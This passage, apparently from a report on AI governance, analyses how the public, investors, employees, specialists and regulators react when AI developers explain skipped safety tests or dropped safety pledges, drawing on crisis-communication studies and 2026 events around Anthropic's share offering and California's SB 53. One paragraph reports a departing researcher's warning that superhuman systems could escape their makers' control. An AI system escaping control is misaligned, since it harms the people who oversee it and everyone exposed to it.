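AI companies might hope for leniency because their failures often involve a machine. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, ran eight experiments on how people judge a brand after an error by an algorithm or by a person. Their theory was that people see algorithms as less able to form intentions, hold them less responsible, and so respond less negatively to the brand. Three of their tests show the pattern:

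| Scenario | Measure | Algorithm's error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investment firm loses its customers' money | Attitude to the brand | 4.55 | 3.63 |
| A retailer's charity campaign refers to the "Chinese Virus" | Donation through the retailer, out of 150 cents | 20.7 cents | 7.8 cents |
| An advice website gives poor couples bad financial advice | Pieces of advice that participants then wrote for the site | 3.19 | 2.49 |

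The donations and advice make this evidence stronger than usual, because participants gave up money or effort instead of only ticking a box. When the investment scenario included no error, people liked the firm about equally whether it used algorithms or employees, so the advantage came from how they judged the mistake.

Srinivasan and Abi also found that people judged an algorithm's error more harshly when the algorithm had human features such as a name, learned from data, did a subjective task, or interacted with the user. These experiments compared algorithms with each other, so they show that the advantage over human error shrinks under these conditions, not necessarily that it reverses. A modern chatbot meets all four conditions. It learned from data, answers questions of taste and judgement in conversation, and may have a human name. The brands in the experiments had also only used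 an algorithm, whereas an AI developer builds and sells one. For both reasons, a developer should expect much less leniency than the investment firm got.

Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, along with the companies' statements and the media coverage. They found that several of the usual crisis responses could be effective and others tended to fail. They also saw a newer strategy emerging, in which a company takes advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. In one form, called "mirroring", the company blames the public for misusing the technology.

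*Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) tested mirroring on 586 Americans. Participants read a news story that blamed an airline, its chatbot, the chatbot's developer or the customers for a chatbot failure, then a statement in which the airline blamed its customers. When the story hadn't blamed the customers, the airline's reputation averaged 4.29 out of 7 if the statement also expressed empathy with customers, and 3.46 if it didn't. Every participant read a statement that blamed customers, so the experiment can't show whether an apology would have done better. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 58 people who had read similar stories reached no consensus about who was responsible, and that confusion makes mirroring possible.

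Neither line of research covers a decision by management to drop a promise. The company, not an algorithm or a user, chose both the old policy and the new one, so there is little uncertainty about who is accountable. The research applies only when an automated system fails. If such a system failed to run a safety test before a release, for instance, the developer could reasonably expect some leniency for the error itself, but less for letting the release go ahead without anybody checking.

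### Which shortfalls look like mistakes

None of these experiments used an AI safety promise, so it takes some guesswork to sort typical shortfalls into those people would see as mistakes and those they would see as bad faith. *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (2018) proposes that audiences react badly when they both see a large gap between words and deeds and interpret it as hypocrisy, though it notes that the consequences aren't always severe. That interpretation seems likely to depend on whether the shortfall could have been accidental, whether the company gained from it, and who revealed it.

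| Shortfall | Likelier reading | Why | What could change people's minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that is three weeks late | Mistake | Lateness has many innocent causes, and the company still accepts the duty | A third late report, or a pattern of reports that appear only after launches |
| A skipped test | Mistake if the company reveals it, bad faith if somebody else does | Outsiders can't see why it happened, so they will probably judge by how they found out | Records showing what managers knew before the release |
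| An unmet pledge of money, staff or computing power | Bad faith | The company controls its own budget and had many chances to put things right | Evidence of a shortage that hit its commercial teams just as hard |
| A threshold rewritten to be looser | Bad faith | Nobody rewrites a policy by accident, and the company gains from the change | A change made long before any model came near the threshold |

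Breaking a resource pledge may look like bad faith, even to people who think of the pledge as a minor promise. Suppose a developer says it will give a fifth of its computing power to safety research, and two years later the researchers have had only a twentieth. No single decision broke the promise, and each month's shortfall may have had a respectable reason, such as an urgent product launch. But outsiders will see only the total, which looks like a steady preference for products over safety. The developer also got credit for the pledge as soon as it announced it. The philosopher Paul Bloomfield, whom Fritz quotes, defines hypocrisy roughly as gaining an unfair advantage from a double standard.

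Timing probably matters most for a rewritten threshold. Fritz gives the example of Joe Biden, who in June 2019 dropped his support for a ban on federal funding of most abortions. He was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, and his campaign had confirmed his support for the ban earlier the same week. Biden said he changed his position because Republican attacks on Planned Parenthood had left access to abortion unequal. Few people believed him, though the reason could have been true. A developer that loosens a threshold days before releasing a model that would have crossed it will have the same difficulty being believed.

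A developer that drops a safety commitment can best defend itself by showing that the original promise was a mistake. If it set the wrong limit because nobody knew how to measure the danger, then changing the limit corrects an error of skill, which people forgive more easily than dishonesty. This argument works better for a technical threshold than for a promise to pause, because a company can tell without any measurements that pausing would be expensive.

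### The argument that open revision shows good faith

Developers who publicly revise a commitment and give their reasons argue that this is what an honest company does. A company acting in bad faith could more easily keep the impressive text and secretly ignore it, or interpret it so narrowly that it never applies. A company that publishes a new version tells critics exactly what has changed and invites them to object. Fritz warns that calling every change of mind hypocritical can create real hypocrisy, because leaders who expect a backlash may publicly keep up a position they have privately abandoned.

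The evidence partly supports the developers. People in the first study by Lewin and Warren preferred a company that disclosed its own bad news. In Teeny's final experiment, a man who opposed capital punishment and then voted for it seemed less hypocritical if participants learned that he had happened to hear speakers make the moral case for it. The main evidence against the developers comes from Kreps and colleagues, whose study described leaders who also changed position openly and gave reasons. One difference is that Teeny's participants learned what had happened to the man, while Kreps's leaders mostly just said they had reconsidered. A developer might therefore do better to describe the test result or failed trial that changed its mind than to restate its values.

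Publicly revising a safety commitment is some evidence of honesty when the commitment is voluntary and outsiders can't check it, because a dishonest company could ignore it instead. Under California's SB 53, a company that ignores its published commitments takes a legal risk, so even a cynical company would prefer to rewrite them. Open revision will therefore become weaker evidence of honesty as more safety commitments gain legal force.

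### An experiment that could settle it

A good experiment would keep the danger the same and vary only how the company dropped its promise. Participants would read about a fictional developer that promised an outside safety test before every major release, then released a model without one. In one version, the company skipped the test while the promise was still in force. In the other, it changed its policy a week before the release so that the model no longer needed a test.

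The promise itself would come in three wordings:

- **Moral:** "Releasing an untested model would be wrong, because other people would bear the danger. We will have every major model tested first."
- **Practical:** "Outside testing finds faults early and saves us expensive repairs. We will have every major model tested first."
- **Practical and revisable:** the practical wording, followed by "We review this policy every year and may change it."

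Each participant would then see one of five responses. In the first, the company apologises and promises to run the test and, if it changed the rule, to restore it. In the second, it denies breaking any commitment, saying either that this was not a major model or that the new policy didn't require a test. In the third, it explains that the test could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. In the fourth, it withdraws the model until the test is done, without comment, and in the fifth it does nothing.

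Before and after the response, participants would divide 100 points among three explanations: a mistake, an honest change of mind, and bad faith. They would also rate the company's integrity, its hypocrisy, and how much they would rely on its next promise. A measure with money at stake would help, as it did for Srinivasan and Abi. Participants could receive a £1 bonus and choose whether to bet it on the company keeping its next promise.

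Finally, the researchers would randomly assign each participant one of three investigation results to read: staff had made an error, managers had sincerely lost faith in the test, or managers had wanted to beat a rival to market. Participants would then give all their ratings again.

| View | Best response to the skipped test | Best response to the rewritten rule | Result that would count against the view |
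|---|---|---|---|
| Admit and correct | Apology, above all if people suspect a mistake | Apology with the old rule restored | Apology does no better than silence, even when people suspect a mistake |
| Dispute the charge | Denial if people suspect bad faith, until the investigation contradicts it | Denial, since the company broke no rule | Apology beats denial even when people suspect bad faith and have no proof |
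| Give reasons | Reasons, if the test really had stopped working | Reasons, with the largest gain under the revisable wording | Reasons make people more suspicious than silence does |
| Let conduct speak | Withdrawal of the model | Withdrawal of the model | An apology or a reason earns as much trust as withdrawal |

The most important comparison is whether apology's advantage over denial differs between the skipped test and the rewritten rule. With 120 people in each of the design's 30 groups, or 3,600 in all, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in that advantage.

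Comparing the three wordings would also show why dropping a moral promise does more damage. If Teeny is right about surprise, the moral wording should do extra damage only among participants who had thought the company unlikely to change its mind. To test this, the researchers should ask participants how likely they think a change is before telling them about the release. If the moral wording does extra damage among all participants, a developer that wants to be able to revise its rules would be safer defending them on practical grounds from the start.

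## Do the findings hold for the audiences AI developers face?

In most of the experiments behind the four views, participants read or watched a single reply from a source they didn't know, then answered questions about it. The students who judged the accountant had never met her, and the participants in Lund had never heard of Renergi, which the researchers had invented. AI developers, by contrast, explain themselves every few weeks to people who already have opinions of them, and some of those people keep the old explanations and compare them with the new ones.

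The experiments are still the best evidence of cause and effect, since random assignment leaves the message as the only systematic difference between groups. But researchers get that control by leaving out the history that real audiences bring. Ma and Zhan found that results changed with the crisis story participants read, which suggests that choices about what to include in an experiment matter.

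The experiments leave out repetition, among other things. An experiment with one message measures only how people respond the first time they hear an excuse. Suppose an outside tester finishes late on one release in five at a well-run developer, and on three in five at a careless one. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the developer is well run should lower that to 25% after hearing "our tester ran late" once, and to under 4% after hearing it for three releases in a row.

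Experimenters also decide who reads what, which a developer can't do. A safety researcher can read a company's prospectus for investors, and an investor can read a departing employee's post.

| Audience | What it can see | What it can do | Evidence on how it reacts to explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Filings, public statements, financial results | Buy, sell, put pressure on managers | Studies of share prices, mostly at older industrial companies |
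| Employees | Internal records and conversations | Object, resign, speak out | Workplace studies, and a few public resignations |
| Safety specialists | Published policies and test results, old and new | Criticise, advise lawmakers, refuse to work there | Their own published reactions |
| The public | Mostly headlines | Change products, vote | Most of the experiments, and some polls |
| Regulators | Whatever the law makes a company hand over | Investigate, sue, seek fines | Almost none |

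### Investors

Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens (2004) studied shareholders, an audience that does get repeated explanations. They analysed 21 years of shareholder letters from 14 companies in pharmaceuticals, food and drink, and industrial equipment, according to Business Journal Daily's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*. Companies that blamed bad results on their own decisions had higher share prices a year later than companies that blamed outside causes such as a weak economy. Investing in the five companies that most blamed themselves would have returned 14% to 19% more than investing in the five that most blamed others.

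This fits the advice to admit fault, but the sample is small and the letters were about weak results rather than broken promises. Good management may explain both the candour and the recovery, as Tiedens herself suggested.

Chen (2012), a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, reports a seemingly opposite result, that investors reacted negatively when managers attributed results to causes inside the company. However, these attributions include taking credit for good results, which the managers in the study tended to do, so investors may have been reacting to claims of credit as well as admissions of fault.

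Investors can also check an excuse. The accounting scholar Michael Kimbrough told the University of Maryland (2014) that they compare a company's explanation with how its industry is doing, and he advised managers to give details outsiders can verify. His study covered 94 companies over 1,790 quarters. Among companies with typical good news, those with the most plausible explanations beat the market by an average of 4.77% over three days, while those with the least plausible ones lost 0.79%. A developer that tells investors "nobody in the industry can run this test yet" should expect them to check whether its competitors have run it.

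The closest study to an accusation of wrongdoing is much older. Marcus and Goodman (1991), in *Victims and Shareholders*, took 112 statements that 15 companies made during crises and measured how each company's shares moved around the day of the report in the *Wall Street Journal*. They estimated the normal return from the share's usual relationship with the market, then subtracted it:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

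Here a and b are estimated from about a year of trading data before the statement. Judges classified each statement as defensive if it denied problems or tried to reassure, and as accommodative if it accepted responsibility or offered a remedy.

| Type of crisis | Average abnormal return, defensive | Average abnormal return, accommodative |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | +0.89% | −0.78% |
| Scandal | −2.68% | +3.22% |
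| Product safety incident | −0.08% | −0.19% |

Only the difference for scandals was statistically significant. Most of the scandals involved bribery or illegal political payments, at companies such as Lockheed, Northrop and Exxon, so they closely resemble the fictional Renergi case. The students in Lund trusted Renergi more when it denied bribery, but these shareholders did better when the company conceded. Marcus and Goodman argued that a scandal is hard to deny and has no obvious group of victims waiting to sue, so a company can concede and end the matter with little harm to itself. The same reasoning seems to apply to a broken safety promise that has injured nobody.

 

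Two days at one company account for most of the gain after scandals, though. Lockheed's abnormal returns were 19.8% and 26.6% for statements reported on 4 and 5 March 1976, and because the two measurement periods overlap, the same jump in share price may be counted twice. Without those two entries, the average for accommodative statements after scandals falls from 3.22% to about 0.9%, which is still better than the average for defensive statements.

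The wording of an apology may matter to investors too. Kennesaw State University's *Marketing Professor Finds Saying “I’m Sorry” Can Move Stocks* (2025) describes an analysis of 224 corporate apologies from 1996 to 2023. Shares tended to fall significantly less, and sometimes rose, when the chief executive said "I apologize" instead of "We apologize". The researchers think investors hear "I" as personal accountability. But chief executives may choose "I" when the problem is easier to own up to, which could also explain the difference.

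### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's listing made investors a much larger audience for its safety promises. The company raised more than $81 billion on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which is critical of Anthropic (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

In its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic had to tell investors about the risks. It warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also understood it to mean that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow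 down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for other companies. If Mowshowitz read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic did more for safety than it had told investors to expect.

Investors may not want a developer to keep every safety promise. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts could consider Anthropic slow and "too safe". An explanation that reassures a safety researcher, such as "we held the model back until we had tested it", could worry a shareholder. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share, which would limit the shareholder's power to do anything except sell.

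Buyers in the offering paid for a fast-growing business, so their purchases can't show what they thought of Anthropic's explanations for weakening its safety policy. They may have accepted the explanations, disliked them, or never read them.

### Employees and safety researchers

Employees can compare an explanation with what they saw happen. In the workplace studies that Shaw and colleagues pooled, adequate explanations made employees less likely to retaliate, but the decisions in such studies mostly affect the employees themselves. Someone who resigns over AI safety is usually worried about harm to everyone else, so a considerate explanation of a pay decision is a poor model for explaining a broken safety commitment to them.

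Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within about a week in February 2026, warning of risks. The report came out eight days before Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the researchers can't have been reacting to the public explanation for dropping the pause, although staff may have known that a change was coming.

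In September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed with him (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

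Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This is bolstering, and it doesn't address Coxon's main charge that the industry was knowingly gambling with people's lives, which a company can't rebut by pointing out that it had mentioned the risk.

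Anthropic also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The description may be the newspaper's own. It would reassure a newcomer, but it could annoy readers who had followed the policy, because they would remember that Anthropic had removed the wording about pausing seven months earlier.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois also answered questions about the industry's warnings that month. She noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". ABC News reported that both companies treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders shortly before they hoped to sell shares.

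A few resignations are weak evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe. Some presumably accepted the company's explanations, while others may have disagreed and stayed for the work or the money. Exit agreements can also keep people quiet. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after public criticism of OpenAI for doing the same. The post compares a co-founder's public remarks about those agreements with former employees' accounts, a kind of check that participants in an experiment could not do.

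### Specialists and the public

Specialists often examine an explanation line by line. In October, Anthony Cimino defended Anthropic's draft bill, writing that it "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Mowshowitz replied that people take a circulated bill to be what a company is asking for, so omissions from it are still a bad sign. Few participants in an experiment would know enough about lawmaking to raise that objection.

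The largest public reaction came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a coalition declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of trading on a reputation for caution after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. In the announcement that accompanied it, the centre made three charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*:

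- Anthropic warns the public about AI that improves itself, but presents the same thing to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge comes from comparing what Anthropic told two audiences. Participants in the experiments in the earlier sections could not make such a comparison, because each saw only the message meant for them.

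The word "quietly" in the statement is hard to defend if it refers to the February change. Anthropic announced that change, published the new text and explained its reasons at length. Amodei had also defended the change in October, saying the company needed flexibility. The signatories don't address any of those reasons. That is some evidence against the view that a good explanation wins over informed critics, though their three-sentence statement left no room to weigh one.

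Not every signature should be counted as a judgment on the February change. Hiscott and Hendrycks put the total at more than 1,000 within a week. The signatories included Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, whose job is to track developers' promises, but also accelerationists who want AI built as fast as possible and are unlikely to object to the loss of a promise to pause. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Some of them also run or have co-founded other AI companies.

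*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it. Those early allies had more reason than most people to believe the company's promises, so they may have felt the change more sharply. Similarly, in the experiment on Clorox and Monsanto, the company with the better reputation lost more from a report that contradicted its claims.

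Most people will have seen these arguments only in headlines. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, summed up the critics' case as a retreat on "regulation promises", which is closer to the third charge than to the second. Someone who read only that summary might not learn that Anthropic had promised to pause, or why it dropped that promise.

Opinion polls about AI don't show whether a company's explanation worked. The JWS Research survey of August 2026 asked Australians whether AI was a risk or an opportunity, but a person can think AI is risky and still trust the company that makes it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic's prospectus would acknowledge public fear and anger about AI companies, but that anger has many causes besides safety policies.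 To learn whether an explanation worked, a pollster would have to ask about a named company before and after it gave the explanation, and separate respondents who had heard it from those who hadn't.

### Regulators and California's SB 53

A regulator can demand documents and seek penalties, so a company has to choose its words more carefully once its safety framework has legal force. California's SB 53 gives published frameworks that force, so admitting a violation and falsely denying one both carry legal risk, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. The law exempts statements about compliance that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

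| What the company says | Under a voluntary framework | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| "We broke our policy." | It risks its reputation | It also hands the state evidence for a penalty of up to $1 million |
| "We complied." | It risks embarrassment if proof emerges | A false claim may be a second violation |
| "The rule was ambiguous." | It buys time | It may support a good-faith defence, but the company wrote the rule |
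| "We have changed the rule." | It can choose whether to give reasons | It must publish reasons if the change is material |
| "No comment." | It leaves the accusation standing | It avoids a false statement, but not the duty to publish |

OpenAI's denial that it broke SB 53 should carry slightly more weight than its earlier denial about GPT-4.1, because the company had more to lose if the SB 53 denial was false.

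SB 53 requires developers to give reasons for a material revision. This could improve explanations, because critics will be able to compare a company's successive filed justifications. But the law doesn't require the reasons to be good, so lawyers could also write careful paragraphs that satisfy it without persuading anyone.

A company can also respond by promising less in the document that the state can enforce. Whatever Anthropic's motive was for the second framework that Calvin criticised, having two documents is attractive to any developer because it can keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and make only modest commitments in the enforceable one. Outsiders then need to ask which document an explanation refers to.

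A developer found to have misled the public might lose more from the reaction of investors and customers than from the fine. A 1% fall in the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion costs its shareholders $15 billion, which is 15,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

### When one company's excuse hurts the others

One developer's failure can lower trust in its competitors. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that this happens only if people easily connect the companies and see the failure as a symptom of something the companies share. People might connect companies that work in the same industry or advertise the same values, for example. Research suggests that people see AI systems as much more alike than human workers, which leaves AI developers especially exposed.

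In one of Wang and Laufer's cases, *Sports Illustrated* published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names in 2023, and other media companies that used AI then faced scrutiny too. In another, a Cruise robotaxi failed to recognise a pedestrian, and cities suspended approvals for other companies' trials. Wang and Laufer chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they don't show how often spillover happens. They also report that Waymo's and Zoox's share prices fell after the Cruise accident, although neither company had its own listed shares at the time.

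A developer's explanation can affect how far the damage spreads. Blaming a misconfigured server limits the problem to that developer, but saying that no company can reliably test for dangerous abilities casts doubt on all of them. Koo, Wu and Yeung similarly found, in *Earnings Attribution and Information Transfers*, that when managers attributed earnings news to industry-wide trends, the share prices of similar companies tended to move in the same direction.

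Several of Anthropic's reasons for its February change applied to the whole industry, such as slow governments and tests that can't settle whether a model is dangerous. Anyone who believed those reasons should also have become more doubtful of every other developer's framework. A competitor can try to limit this doubt by saying that it behaves differently, as Anthropic's Dave Orr did in Sydney when he said his company would have reported a breach within days. But that claim also gives people a reason to check the company's own record.

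Critics can also limit spillover. The introduction to the MisAnthropic Statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, then singles Anthropic out for presenting itself as a safety company. That may concentrate the blame on Anthropic, but it may equally teach people to distrust the next company that advertises its caution.

### Other reasons for the reactions

None of these cases isolates the effect of an explanation. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) recounts that in the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model and later released it, and filed to go public. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the White House shut down its flagship models. Someone whose opinion of Anthropic changed between January and June could have been reacting to any of these events.

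Customers may also stay with a developer they distrust if its model is the best for their work. Share prices depend partly on the market and on expectations about interest rates, chips and competitors. The pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported came so soon after the listing that investors had hardly any ordinary days to compare it with.

A rough calculation shows how little one case can reveal. Let d be the effect of an explanation on a share price and s the typical size of the share's daily movements after removing the market's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a researcher needs about

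(2.8 × s / d)²

separate events. If an apology is worth 1% and the shares typically move 3% a day for other reasons, that comes to about 71 apologies. Only a handful of leading AI developers have listed shares, and at companies such as Google and Microsoft most of the share price depends on other businesses.
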